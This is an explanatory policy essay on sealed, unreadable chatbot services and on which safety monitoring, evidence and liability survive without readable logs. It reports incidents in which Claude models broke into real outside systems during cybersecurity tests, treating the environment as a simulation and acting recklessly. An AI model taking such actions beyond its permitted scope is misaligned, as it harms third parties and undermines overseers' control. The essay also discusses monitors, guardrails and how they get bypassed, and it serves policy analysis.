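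Human review intrudes on people even when nobody calls the police. In a proposed class action covered by Law360, two users say that OpenAI misled them about such review. If outside companies' staff read users' chats, as the plaintiffs allege, those chats may have been unusually sensitive, since a user who describes being abused or wanting to die is more likely than most to trigger a classifier.

### Which steps fail when the provider can't read

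As Christakis and Swire point out, ordinary monitoring depends on the provider having the plaintext. The table shows what happens to each step on a service like Incognito Chat, which runs in an enclave, stores nothing and hides which account sent each request.

| Step | What the provider needs | What happens on the sealed service |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a message | Plaintext | Still possible inside the enclave, but the provider doesn't see the result |
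| Review by a person | Plaintext | Impossible unless the user shares the chat |
| Compare a user's chats | Stored chats or scores, linked to one account | Impossible |
| Ban an account | Knowledge of which account broke the rules | Possible only with evidence from elsewhere |
| Catch a banned user who returns | Details of the earlier account | Possible, but few accounts will have been banned for what users wrote |
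| Report a threat to police | The text and the user's identity | Impossible unless somebody else supplies them |

Lumo and providers with zero data retention lose less, because they can still screen each message as it arrives, though they can't compare a user's chats later. When a model runs on the user's own computer, its developer can't do any of this monitoring.

User reports can't replace a company's own detection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both as ways of finding abuse. On a messaging app, the person who receives a threat can report it. In a chatbot conversation, the only person present is the one planning the harm, who has no reason to report it. Reporting works better when the chatbot itself has upset or misled the user.

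Christakis and Swire expect companies with sealed services to disclose fewer referrals in their transparency reports. The reports would then be harder to interpret, since a drop could mean either that fewer people were dangerous or that the provider could no longer see them.

### Finding out why a model failed

Some safety work concerns the model's behavior more than the user's. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

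To reach conclusions like these, investigators need a record of what the model wrote and did. An attacked company's logs can show a break-in, but not whether the model treated the target as part of an exercise. Sealing customers' chats would not have hidden the records in these four cases, because the incidents happened during tests. But if a customer's AI agent did the same thing from inside an enclave that kept no records, the provider might learn of the attack from the victim and have no transcript to examine.

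Providers also need real conversations to measure how often dangerous situations arise. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or at least 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Testers can use invented prompts to learn how a model answers a suicidal user, but not how many users are suicidal.

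Some failures appear only after a long exchange. Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford University who studied harmful chatbot conversations, told The Logic that these conversations go on much longer when the chatbot claims to have feelings or to be conscious. Researchers can sometimes do such work without the provider by asking users to donate their saved chats. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they have no saved copy of an incognito chat to donate.

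In testimony on Canadian policy, Moore, Lin and Ong (2026) asked for rules requiring companies to publish their safety evaluations and crisis procedures, or for a trusted outside evaluator, or both. They stressed that everyone in their study who had been harmed was an adult, so rules that protect only minors would not be enough. An outside evaluator could still send its own prompts to a sealed chatbot, but it could not check whether real users were getting worse answers.

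Stored logs don't guarantee outside oversight either. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A month later, the company went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner, who wanted documents for a separate investigation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Still, outsiders can fight for access to logs that exist, and in December the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits refused to keep most of the shooter's chats sealed.

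### Evidence for people whom a chatbot harmed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His father searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. Adam's parents sued OpenAI that August and quoted the conversations at length. They alleged that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but did not end the conversation or alert anyone. OpenAI has used the same conversations in its defense, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

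If Adam had used a service like Incognito Chat, the conversation would have disappeared from the phone when Adam left the chat. Adam's parents might never have learned that a chatbot was involved. They could have recovered the text only if Adam had turned on the optional feature that saves a report. With a locally run model or an encrypted history, they would have needed to unlock the device or account.

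This loss differs from the loss to police because the person who needs the transcript is often the user or the user's family. The Logic mentions seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT had caused delusions and mental health crises. Such plaintiffs would want a complete copy of what the chatbot told them. A design that lets users keep a history encrypted with their own key serves them better than one that deletes everything, though an opponent in another lawsuit could then obtain that copy.

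### Duties to log and report

Few laws directly forbid a sealed chatbot, but several assume that the provider can see what happens on its service.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health. A developer with a sealed service could report incidents it learned about from victims, police or the press. But it might be unable to document what the model said, and it would never hear of many cases. Because keeping track of incidents is an active duty, the AI Office could ask such a developer what it does to find them.

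The Act's separate six-month rule for logs from "high-risk" systems should be easier to meet. An enclave can export a record of when the system ran and which software version it used, without including the prompt. That record might still not be enough to trace why the system rejected a particular job applicant.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers some chatbot features, such as web search. Articles 15 and 24 of the law, which OpenAI cites, require companies to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including their use of automated tools and human reviewers. The reports must also include indicators of the automated tools' accuracy. Companies usually measure accuracy by having people check a sample of decisions, which a sealed service doesn't allow.

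In the United States, the main reporting duties depend on what the provider knows. The federal statute on child abuse material applies when a provider has actual knowledge of it, and expressly does not require providers to monitor their users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A provider that discovers less therefore has less to report and still complies with both laws.

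Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. This count doesn't depend on the provider investigating anyone. If the law covers a sealed chatbot, its operator will need some way to count referrals without reading the chats.

### Whether a provider that can't know escapes liability

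Christakis and Swire call one consequence of sealed chats "no knowledge, no liability". They observe that recent lawsuits against chatbot companies rely on what the provider knew or should have known. A company that looks more carefully for danger creates more evidence that can be used against it in such a lawsuit. On this view, if a company can't read chats, no one can show that it read a threat and ignored it.

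OpenAI's legal position after Tumbler Ridge gives the argument some support. Plaintiffs now cite the flags, internal debate and ban that resulted from its monitoring. They filed 30 new suits in September, on top of seven earlier ones (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia filed its own later that month. OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

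It would be very hard to sue the operator of a sealed service for failing to warn the police. The closest precedent is probably *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California decision that required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Courts have not settled whether any such duty applies to an AI company. Even if it does, Meta, unlike a therapist, would not know about the threat.

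Claims about the product itself concern whether the company released an unreasonably dangerous chatbot or hid what it knew about the risks, so they don't require the provider to have read any conversations. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious safety risks, as NBC News (2026) reported. Even in the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Corley described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter, who had presented herself as a minor with mental health problems, as "a central issue". ChatGPT would have given the same responses whether or not anyone at OpenAI could read them.

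Christakis and Swire concede that plaintiffs could still argue the provider "should have known" enough to reduce the harm. They expect courts to look less at how the company handled individual chats and more at how it designed the classifiers and trained the model to refuse. Plaintiffs would have plenty of material, because Meta has logs from its ordinary chatbot that show how people use it and where it fails, as well as test results and news reports about other companies' models. Meta could hardly claim not to know that a suicidal teenager might use Incognito Chat.

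A plaintiff might also argue that sealing the service was careless because the company gave up its only way to intervene. The provider would answer that the design protects millions of people from hackers, staff and unjustified searches, which is a strong reply if the evidence shows that privacy was its purpose. An internal email recommending sealed chats to avoid lawsuits would help the plaintiff considerably. Where a law requires actual knowledge, American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said that deliberate ignorance requires believing that a fact very probably exists and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A general awareness that some users are dangerous probably doesn't meet that test.

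"No knowledge, no liability" is therefore too broad, but missing evidence may protect a sealed provider more than its lack of knowledge does. A family that sues over a defective chatbot still has to prove what it said and that its words contributed to a death. Without a transcript, the claim may fail however bad the design was. But if the user has the only copy and produces just the worst pages, the provider can't show the court the rest, including any messages in which the chatbot urged the user to get help.

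## Safety checks that work without readable logs

A sealed chatbot can still check for dangerous requests, because software inside the enclave has to read each prompt to answer it. The check can stop the chatbot from helping someone build a weapon, but nobody outside the enclave learns the result. Several proposals would let a little information out so that bans, human review or police reports become possible again.

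| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Who learns what | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The chat | An encrypted refusal | Only the user | Incognito Chat |
| Safety classifier | Prompt and reply | An encrypted refusal | Only the user | Incognito Chat |
| Temporary block | Repeated attempts to get around the rules | An encrypted notice | Only the user | Meta's chatbot |
| User report | A chat the user picks | That chat, in plaintext | The provider's reviewers | Incognito Chat |
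| Rate limit | An anonymous credential | Acceptance or rejection | The provider learns that some valid user made a request | Incognito Chat |
| Anonymous ban | A one-time ticket and a classifier's verdict | A strike against the ticket | The provider learns that somebody broke a rule | Research only |
| Aggregate statistics | Many users' data | Totals with random noise | The provider learns about trends | Google's Recorder app |
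| Threshold release | A chat with a high risk score | The chat and the user's identity | Reviewers, perhaps police | OpenAI has announced a plan |

### Refusals and blocks inside Meta's enclave

Meta trains the model behind Incognito Chat to refuse some requests. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said it declines or redirects certain questions, according to Quartz (2026). Separate classifiers also score the prompt and the reply. If a score passes a threshold set by Meta, the user gets a refusal even if the model would have answered. Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2 as one of these classifiers, but they rely on a Meta page about the older Llama 3 models, so Incognito Chat may now use others.

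Meta also hides the amount of traffic between the main program and the classifiers, because its staff might otherwise work out which chats had triggered a classifier. A refusal is usually shorter than an answer, so the size of the encrypted reply could still suggest that a chat had triggered one unless Meta pads the reply.

These checks can miss ambiguous requests, new tricks for getting around the rules, and harmful plans presented as fiction. Ordinary chatbots have the same weaknesses, but their providers can find a successful trick in the logs and retrain the model. Meta won't see a trick that works in Incognito Chat unless a user reports it or someone also tries it elsewhere.

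Christakis and Swire write that Meta's chatbot temporarily blocks people who keep trying to get around its safeguards, and that an enclave can do this without informing Meta. The server keeps nothing between requests, but it can count failed attempts in the current chat because the phone resends the whole conversation each time. It has no record of earlier chats, so a block that outlasts the chat would have to be stored on the phone or in the user's credentials.

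In-enclave checks work best when the model can give the right response in the conversation. For example, it can give a suicidal user a crisis line's number without anyone else knowing about the chat.

### Reports sent by the user

A person at Meta can review an incognito chat only if the user reports it, which sends the chosen exchange to Meta in readable form. These reports are easier to fake than reports on an ordinary service because the provider has no copy to check them against. The enclave could prevent this by signing a hash of each prompt and reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents. A family could use such a signature to prove what a chatbot told their child, and a litigant could use it to prove that a saved chat obtained in discovery was genuine.

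### Limiting use without tracking the user

Each of Meta's anonymous credentials works only a limited number of times, which makes it harder to flood the service with requests. Anonymous Credit Tokens, a draft protocol hosted by the internet standards body IETF (2025), would let services issue and deduct credits without tracking their customers.

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose a way to catch anyone who spends the same credit twice. The user's app holds a secret number, *k*, and derives another number, *a*, for each credit. With every request it sends *x*, a hash of the prompt, and

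*y* = *k* + *a* × *x*

Suppose *k* is 17 and *a* is 5. If *x* is 3, the app sends 3 and 32. The provider can't work out *k*, because many pairs of *k* and *a* would give the same result. If the user spends that credit again on a prompt whose hash is 10, the app sends 10 and 67. The provider can now calculate that *a* is (67 − 32) ÷ (10 − 3) = 5 and that *k* is 32 − 5 × 3 = 17. Anyone who knows *k* can claim the user's deposit.

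Users would put down a second deposit. If a prompt broke the provider's rules, the provider could destroy this deposit but not keep it, so it would make no money from false accusations. The provider reads the prompt in this proposal, so in a sealed service, software in the enclave would have to judge the prompt instead.

In the discussion of the proposal, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face warned that reply lengths and response times could reveal which anonymous requests came from the same person. The engineer suggested offering only a few fixed reply lengths and estimated that the unused space would add 20 to 40 percent to the cost.

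### Banning someone without knowing who they are

Rate limits do little against a person who needs only a few answers. An ordinary provider could close that person's account, but an anonymous service can't identify the account or determine whether ten flagged chats came from ten people or one. Meta can refuse new credentials to an account it has banned for other reasons, but its published design doesn't use credentials to punish people for what they ask in incognito chats.

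Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, designed a way to ban anonymous users, with Wikipedia editors as their example. A sealed chatbot could adapt it as follows:

1. The user's app keeps a record of the user's strikes. The server stores only a cryptographic commitment to the record, which prevents the user from altering it but doesn't reveal its contents.
2. With each request, the app sends a new one-time ticket and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the user isn't banned.
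3. If a classifier in the enclave flags the chat, the service posts the ticket on a public list with an instruction to add a strike.
4. The app checks the list for its own tickets and updates the record. It must prove that it has done so recently, for example within 24 hours, or the service will reject its next request.

The service learns that somebody got a strike, but not who. In tests of the original design, the server took less than 4 milliseconds to check a proof, and the app usually took less than a second to log in. *Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to online communities, where users can post under a new name whenever they like but can still lose the right to post.

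A strike system would let a sealed service act on repeated flags, which are much better evidence than a single flag. But the classifier would still make mistakes, and users who wanted a person to consider an appeal would have to show that person the chat.

Banned users can also open new accounts. *ShadowBlock* (2025) notes that platforms try to prevent this by linking accounts to identifiers such as Social Security numbers, which may discourage people from speaking freely. With anonymous credentials, a provider could check someone's identity once without being able to connect it to their chats. The police couldn't connect it either, so an anonymous ban would stop someone from using the chatbot but wouldn't alert anyone to a threat.

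### Counting dangers without reading chats

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024) that a model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes any description that contains private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group.

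In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats, Clio recovered the topics with 94 percent accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final output. Analyzing 100,000 chats cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern not visible in any single conversation.

Clio isn't yet a substitute for readable logs, because it starts with conversations that Anthropic holds. The study excluded customers with zero retention. Anthropic could ban the spam network only because it could trace the pattern back to accounts.

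Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy either. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool with one, called differential privacy. The tool adds random noise so that the published results would be almost as likely without any one person's data. A setting called ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. If ε is 1, the limit is a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

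*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google already combines this method with enclaves in the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts and uploads some transcripts, which the enclave can decrypt only for approved kinds of analysis. A small model inside the enclave sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only the noisy totals. Outsiders can inspect the code and rebuild it to check that it matches what Google runs.

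The operator of a sealed chatbot could use the same method to estimate how many users discuss suicide, or to count the crisis referrals that California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to report. An error of a few dozen wouldn't matter in a total of many thousands.

Heavy users make such counts harder to protect. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that someone with many conversations can affect both how the software groups chats and the figures for several groups. If one person can add 50 chats to a total, the software must either add roughly 50 times as much noise as it would for one chat or limit how many chats it counts per person. That limit would be hard to enforce in a service that can't tell which chats belong to the same person.

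A lone attacker won't show up in any of these statistics, because Clio discards small groups and differential privacy hides the effect of any one person.

### Releasing a chat when its risk score is high

Under OpenAI's planned client-side encryption for ChatGPT, automated systems would look for serious dangers, such as threats to someone's life, and might send those conversations to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers," according to the announcement quoted in Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025).

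OpenAI didn't explain how reviewers would read a chat that the company can't. Software in an enclave or on the phone could score each conversation and release it to reviewers if the score crossed a threshold. On a service that hides who is asking, the app would also have to include the user's identity in each encrypted request so that the enclave could release it with the chat.

OpenAI already makes a similar exception for images from business customers with zero data retention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that the company may keep images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them.

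Automatic release is much riskier for text because real threats are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100 million conversations contain a real threat. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations would release 99 conversations with real threats and about 100,000 without one.

| | Conversations | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 100 | 99% | 99 |
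| No threat | 99,999,900 | 0.1% | About 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. On an ordinary service, reviewers read the flagged chats and dismiss most of them. Reviewers make mistakes too, but they can usually recognize a crime novel or a joke, and few of the people they clear ever learn that they were flagged.

If the enclave sends every flagged chat to reviewers, about 1,000 people lose the privacy they were promised for each real threat found. If it sends the chats straight to the police, officers have to separate real threats from false alarms, and each innocent person risks a visit like the one in Strasbourg. If errors were random, someone who has one chat a day would have about a 30 percent chance of having at least one exposed within a year. In practice, the errors would mostly affect people who often write about violence or abuse, such as novelists and survivors.

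Half the flags would be correct only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless chat in a million. Adding a second classifier with the same accuracy could in theory achieve this, cutting the false flags to about 100 while still catching 98 of the threats. But this works only if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and a convincing fictional murder scene may fool both.

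Even the 0.1 percent error rate is optimistic. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the classifier that Christakis and Swire mention, on a set of toxic and harmless chatbot messages. It caught 54 percent of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the safe ones. A provider could reduce false flags by raising the threshold, but would then miss more threats.

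False alarms would also obscure trends in the statistics. If real threats doubled from 100 to 200, total flags would rise by about 99, but chance alone could easily move a total of 100,000 by several hundred.

Automatic release also gives the provider a readable copy that a court can demand. Some people might trigger a release on purpose. When OpenAI first described its police referrals, Futurism asked how the company would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get the enemy's home raided.

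### The earlier dispute over scanning phones

Apple proposed a similar release system for photos in August 2021. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would have compared its hash with hashes of known child abuse images. Apple could have decrypted the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them, and a person would have checked them before Apple reported the user. After strong criticism, Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. That year, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to look for abuse material.

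The case for this kind of scanning is strong. The images record real crimes against children, and the victims suffer again each time somebody shares the images. A hash match reveals nothing about a person's other photos, and almost nobody has an innocent reason to store 30 known abuse images. Child-safety groups can fairly argue that a system with those limits would intrude on very few innocent people.

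This argument is weaker for chatbot text. There is no database of known threats to match against, so a classifier has to infer what the writer means. Grooming is the hardest case for a sealed service, because the evidence may exist only in the text and a child may be in immediate danger. But automatically releasing flagged chats would also expose parents, teachers and former victims who ask about abuse.

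Critics of Apple's plan objected that governments could order the company to add other images to the list, such as political posters. The same objection applies to chatbots. In 2016, Apple could tell a court that the FBI was demanding software that didn't exist. A provider that had already built a release channel would find it much harder to argue that an order was burdensome, because it might only need to lower a threshold or add a category such as protests or abortion.

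The provider could write the categories, and a daily limit on releases, into the enclave's measured software. Outsiders could then see from the transparency log that the software had changed. This would expose a secret expansion of the categories or the limit, though the provider could still expand them openly. Meta already logs a hash of the thresholds that its safety checks use.

### Proving which checks ran

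Remote attestation can also cover safety checks, because they are part of the software in the enclave. With Incognito Chat, the optional report on a user's phone includes hashes of the models that check for harmful content, so two users could compare reports to see whether they got the same models. But Meta keeps its models private, so outsiders can't tell from a hash how many threats the checks miss.

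Jin and colleagues went further by making the check public. They ran an AI agent in an enclave together with an open-source guardrail, a program that screens what the agent does and writes. The enclave's chip signs a statement that identifies the guardrail's code and includes a hash of the user's message and the reply. Anyone can verify the statement without seeing the agent's private instructions.

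The researchers tampered with the guardrail, the signed statement or the reply in 210 trials, and verification detected every change. Replies and safety checks took 25 to 38 percent longer in the enclave, and creating the proof added about a tenth of a second. The server they used cost 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave needed more memory.

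A valid proof doesn't mean that the reply is safe. Guardrails make mistakes, and a dishonest operator can study an open-source one until they find a way past it. The safety classifier in these tests ran on an outside company's servers. The proof showed that the guardrail had called it, but users still had to trust that company.

Jin and colleagues compare their method with attestable audits, a 2025 approach by Schnabl and colleagues that proves a model has passed a set of safety tests. This could suit Meta, because an enclave could run agreed tests on a private classifier and publish signed error rates without revealing the classifier's parameters. But the error rates would be measured on test conversations, which may differ from what people write when they think their conversations are private.

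### Sealed chats for some models, monitoring for others

A provider could seal chats with its ordinary models and monitor only chats with models that could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anthropic's rule of keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days is somewhat similar, although its ordinary chats aren't sealed.

This compromise makes sense for hacking, because a check on single requests can easily miss attackers who split their work across several requests, as the Chinese group using Claude did. Most people who ask about a divorce or an illness don't need the most powerful model, so they could keep their privacy.

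*SECNEURON* (2025) proposes locking specific abilities in models that run on people's own computers. The developer encrypts the model once and gives each user keys only for permitted tasks. A user without the key for writing code couldn't unlock that ability through prompting. But a user with the keys might copy the unlocked model for others, and anyone could choose an open-weight model without locks.

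Under tiered access, people with good reasons to use the strongest models, such as security researchers and doctors, would also have to accept readable logs, which could end up in court. The provider would also need to keep revising which capabilities require monitoring, because open-weight models catch up within months. A capability that needs monitoring in January may be available without it by summer.

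Tiered access would do little about violence or suicide, because neither requires an especially capable model. The Tumbler Ridge shooter and Adam Raine both used ordinary ChatGPT, which would probably be in the sealed tier under this scheme.
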